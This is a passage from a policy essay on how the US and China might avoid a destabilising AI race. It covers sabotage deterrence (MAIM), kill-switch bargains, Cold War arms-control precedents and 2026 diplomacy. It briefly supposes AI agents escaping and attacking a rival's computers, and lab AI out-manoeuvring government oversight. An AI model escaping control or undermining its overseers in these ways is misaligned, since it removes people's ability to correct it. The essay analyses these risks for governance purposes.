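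Such a deal is hard to sustain in a fast takeoff because it requires a low chance that any given discovery will be decisive. In the example above, that chance is 10%, and the leader makes a discovery in 40% of periods, so the agreement lasts 25 periods on average. The laggard also can't attack in the model. Its only alternative to the deal is to race, so it accepts second place and bears the loss in every later period. A government that expected to be left with a tenth of the gains would consider other options. Sharing can keep the laggard's threat to race credible until the leader reaches transformative AI, but it doesn't make the winner's promises about what happens afterwards more believable.

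Letting the gap grow is risky too. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Allan Dafoe find that a state that has fallen behind may have an incentive to take safety risks to catch up. Suppose, for example, that winning is worth 100, losing 20 and a disaster 0, and that cutting corners on safety brings a 20% chance of disaster. If cutting corners raises the laggard's chance of winning from 10% to 40%, its expected payoff rises from 28 to about 42. If it raises the leader's chance from 90% to 99%, the leader's expected payoff falls from 92 to about 79. So a government that widens its lead to make itself safer may push its rival to take more risks.

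### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

A laggard that can't trust the leader's promises might instead prevent the shift in power. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that major powers can already do this. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. In their view, any state that tries to dominate its rivals through AI should expect them to disable its project, because they would be in danger whether it kept control of the AI or lost it.

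The proposal includes a ladder of responses:

1. espionage against AI developers
2. covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run so that the model performs badly
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants
4. physical attacks on the same targets
5. wider hostilities, or threats against things unrelated to AI

Hendrycks and colleagues think that states could not easily protect themselves from sabotage. Moving a large data centre underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and rivals could sabotage it while it was being built. They recommend that states make the escalation ladder clear to each other, build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. The threat of sabotage would also give states leverage to demand inspections. In their view, all this could work without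 a long treaty negotiation, provided everyone understood the situation.

The earlier example shows how tempting sabotage could be. Suppose the laggard loses 50, a year's share, by attacking, and the states go on dividing the gains equally if the attack succeeds. The laggard should attack if it thinks the chance of success is above about 28%, even if the leader has offered it all of this year's gains. If the chance of success were 50%, the laggard would accept up to a 30% risk of a war that left it with nothing.

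But even if attacking makes sense for the laggard, the threat of an attack may not deter the leader. The leader gains 360 if its project succeeds, so with an even chance of being sabotaged it still expects to gain 180. It would go ahead unless a successful attack also destroyed something worth more than 360 to it. The result might then be a series of attacks instead of the stable standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues predict.

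Detection is a more basic problem. Sabotage under MAIM has to come before the rival succeeds, on the basis of an intelligence estimate, whereas nuclear retaliation answers an attack that has already happened. Spies might find a giant new data centre without learning what it was for. A state that waited for certainty could act too late, but if it acted sooner it might attack a harmless project.

Escalation is also hard to control because it depends on how the victim interprets an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge so that nobody misreads an attack, but they also value cyberattacks that leave few traces. These aims conflict, because a developer that blames a software fault for a sabotaged training run learns nothing about its rival's resolve. A developer may also mistake a genuine fault for sabotage and retaliate against its rival.

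A fast takeoff makes sabotage harder to sustain. Sabotage usually delays a project without ending it, and a developer with copies of its model in several places could resume within weeks. If progress is ten times as fast as before, the attacker has to find and disrupt the project ten times as often to impose the same setback. Meanwhile, the leader's AI may be improving the leader's cyber defences.

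States might still resort to sabotage despite these objections. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The Stuxnet computer worm later damaged Iran's programme. These cases show that states facing a power shift consider preventive attack, but neither produced a stable balance of mutual threats.

### Agreeing before the power shifts

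The best time for two governments to strike a bargain is while each can still hurt the other and neither is sure who will lead. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a detailed proposal for such a bargain, called Plan A. In its scenario, which *AI 2040* presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* says the two countries would jointly regulate advanced AI so that each could take its time over safety without fearing that the other was racing ahead.

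*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a plan in which each country would regulate its own companies and everyone could check what the others were doing. It reports that verification would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre. The plan relies on about 99% of AI-relevant computing power being in large data centres that governments can declare. A secret project using smuggled chips would then have too little computing power to keep up.

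Plan A deals with the commitment problem by making progress reversible. If the agreement collapses, the computing power built under it is destroyed. Each country might hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres, or both might build in third countries, America in Mongolia and China in Canada, where the other side could destroy the data centres without killing anyone or starting a world war. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a similar idea, joint off-switches. Under both proposals, the parties agree in advance to allow sabotage, which removes much of the doubt about who attacked and why.

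In the example, a leader that demanded nine tenths would lose the hardware that let it make the demand. However, no switch can erase what researchers have learned, so if better algorithms caused most of the shift, the leader would keep much of its advantage after both sides had destroyed their new chips. The switches also have to work for both sides at once, because a state that found a way to disable its rival's switch could destroy the rival's computing power and keep its own.

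In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose preventing the shift in power altogether by having states prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. They believe their scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, though advances in AI could weaken it, and they say the political will doesn't yet exist. The longer 2025 version acknowledges that the agreement would give up America's lead, might expose sensitive information and would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

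Hendrycks and colleagues are sceptical of a voluntary halt. They argue that armed forces want the same dangerous capabilities that would trigger it, and that states will break a treaty backed by neither verification nor the threat of force. Plan A is meant to provide both, but the two governments would have to install the equipment this requires before either was confident of winning.

### Reciprocity during the Cold War

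The United States and the Soviet Union spent decades trying to restrain each other without a court to enforce their promises. On 31 March 1958, having just finished a series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and urged the United States and Britain to do the same. Both kept testing. In August, President Eisenhower offered to suspend US tests for a year from 31 October, when talks would begin, as long as the Soviet Union also held off. The Soviet Union resumed testing before that date and carried out two more tests in the first days of November. Eisenhower said this released the United States from its offer, but he suspended US tests anyway.

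None of the three tested for almost 34 months. The United States declared at the end of 1959 that it was free to resume testing, but promised to give notice first. France, which was outside the arrangement, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later. It carried out dozens of tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States answered with an underground test on 15 September but didn't begin a new series in the atmosphere until April 1962.

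Eisenhower kept the arrangement alive by forgiving the November tests. Its later collapse shows that detecting a breach at once is not always enough. Everyone could detect the Soviet explosions, but the Soviet Union had prepared for them in secret, and its first tests gave it a lead of several months in atmospheric testing. The two sides then had time to try again, and in August 1963 they and Britain signed a treaty banning all tests except those underground, which were the hardest to verify.

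The United States and the Soviet Union began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969 and signed two agreements in May 1972. One froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited each country to two sites for defences against such missiles, and they later reduced the limit to one. Each country checked the other's compliance by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Both largely kept to the limits, but they put more warheads on each missile, which the freeze allowed.

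The ABM Treaty comes closest to an agreement about a power shift. An effective defence could have let one side attack without fearing retaliation, so both agreed not to build one. In 1983 American intelligence found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the treaty. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States complained throughout those six years but stayed in the treaty, presumably because one radar didn't threaten its ability to retaliate.

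In December 2001 the United States, by then far stronger than Russia, gave six months' notice that it would leave the treaty, citing the threat of missiles from other countries. When the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Russia responded by abandoning another arms treaty, which had never come into force, and did little else. This fits the commitment problem well, although the bargain had lasted thirty years by then.

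The Biological Weapons Convention is the worst of these precedents. The superpowers signed it in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975 without an inspection system. The United States had already ended its offensive programme in 1969, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own behind a civilian front. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, whose deaths the Soviet government blamed on contaminated meat. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 revealed the programme's scale, and President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. The United States had suspected cheating since at least 1980 but did not restart its own programme. The Soviet Union therefore faced few consequences for its breach, as one would expect when a rival can neither prove a violation nor gain by copying it.

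| Event | Time it took |
|---|---|
| Negotiating the first SALT agreements | 30 months |
| Test moratorium, from the last Soviet test to the next | 34 months |
| American return to atmospheric testing after the Soviet resumption | Nearly 8 months |
| Soviet admission about the Krasnoyarsk radar, after its discovery | 6 years |
| Russian admission about biological weapons, after the convention took effect | 17 years |

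A fast takeoff lasts two years at most, so it could end before negotiators finished the equivalent of SALT. The stakes also changed more slowly in the nuclear race. Stafford and Trager observe that once each side could destroy the other, an extra warhead added little, whereas each advance in AI may make the next one more valuable. Throughout most of these cases, both superpowers could survive a mistake and still retaliate. The record is fairly good evidence that enemies can reciprocate under those conditions, but it provides little evidence about a contest that could remove those conditions within months.

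### The United States and China in December 2026

The US and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China also said it was willing to continue talks between the governments, but insisted that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

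The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the US and China were setting up a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The channel could help in a crisis, particularly if one country's AI agents escaped and attacked the other's computers. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said who will staff it or what must happen after a warning. It is also unclear whether the two governments held a separate session of the dialogue in November.

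President Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China's account says that AI should remain under human control but doesn't mention limits on military systems. The article also reports that Xi had already agreed with President Biden in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Even if both sides kept to the understanding, it wouldn't slow AI development.

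American export controls are tightening at the same time. A rule issued on 16 November took effect on the day Trump met Xi. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access may account for a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026, so the rule could matter a good deal. But enforcement may be weak, because Singh also reports a former OpenAI researcher's claim that several Chinese companies trained their latest models on chips they weren't allowed to buy.

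Washington can offer or withhold relief from these controls, as reciprocity requires, but so far it hasn't tied them to China's conduct in AI development. They widen the gap whatever China does, which is the opposite of the technology-sharing deal. In Stafford and Trager's model, merely refraining from export controls counts as sharing. American officials could argue that a larger lead leaves more room for caution, but Chinese leaders have no assurance that Washington would use the lead that way.

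The United States has also ruled out the kind of agreement that would be needed. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports that Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" and required careful management, but that the United States would oppose "anything to control or stifle" it. Xi has called for international cooperation and open-source AI, which he has described as a "symphony" and not a solo performance, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). China would gain from both because it is behind. Neither leader has offered to slow down if the other does.

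The two governments at least meet often. Trump and Xi met in May, September and November and were due to meet again in December, an average of one meeting every two to three months. In the earlier example of a year-long takeoff, rivals who could respond that often would deter a breach worth about 12 when mutual restraint is worth 3. The American and Chinese armed forces held two rounds of talks in November on avoiding accidents and crises, although a memorandum on accident prevention has moved slowly, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

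Assurances at these meetings do little to solve the commitment problem. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, assured China in December that the United States wasn't trying to strangle it or change its regime. Even if China believes him, it has to consider what a later administration with much stronger AI might want. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but Trump's term ends in January 2029.

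### Governments and their own labs

A state can enforce laws against its own labs but not against other states. If the government fines a lab an amount f in every round in which it breaches, the discount factor needed for restraint falls from (T − R)/(T − P) to (T − R − f)/(T − P). With T = 20 and the usual R = 3 and P = 1, a fine of 10 lowers this threshold from 0.89 to 0.37. In the year-long takeoff, restraint would then hold even if rival labs took more than eleven months to respond, compared with 1.3 months without the fine. If the fine is above 17, labs hold back even if they will never deal with each other again.

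Unlike retaliation by racing, a fine hurts only the offender, but delay weakens it. If a court takes two years to impose one, a lab in the year-long takeoff will give it only about an eighth of its weight, so a fine that needed to be 17 would have to be about 137. Rules that require permission in advance therefore suit a takeoff better, such as a licence for large training runs or the waiting period that Amodei has proposed. Inspectors could then stop a run before it gave the lab a lead, so the government wouldn't have to take away the winnings afterwards.

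The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is much weaker. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. NDTV Profit reports that he called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Its reported terms don't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

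The accord may still affect behaviour, because these companies depend on the government for contracts, export licences and permission to build. A company that ignored its auditor might lose some of the government's goodwill. But this is another repeated game, and that risk would deter a company only if it believed the administration cared more about the accord than about winning. Trump's promise never to stifle AI makes that hard to believe.

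Legislation would also do more for relations between states than a president's assurance. A foreign government can read a statute and watch a regulator apply it, but it has to guess how long an assurance will last. Legislatures are slow, which is a serious handicap in responding to a breach, but it also keeps a government from quickly repealing the law and abandoning the restraint it requires. This effect would be weaker if a president could suspend the law in an emergency, and a rival's rapid progress might count as one.

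A government also has to act while it is still stronger than the labs. If a lab's internal systems became far better than the government's at finding legal loopholes, influencing voters or defending computer networks, the government might struggle to enforce its own laws. It could nationalise the lab before then, but a lab that expected this would have a reason to hide its progress from inspectors.
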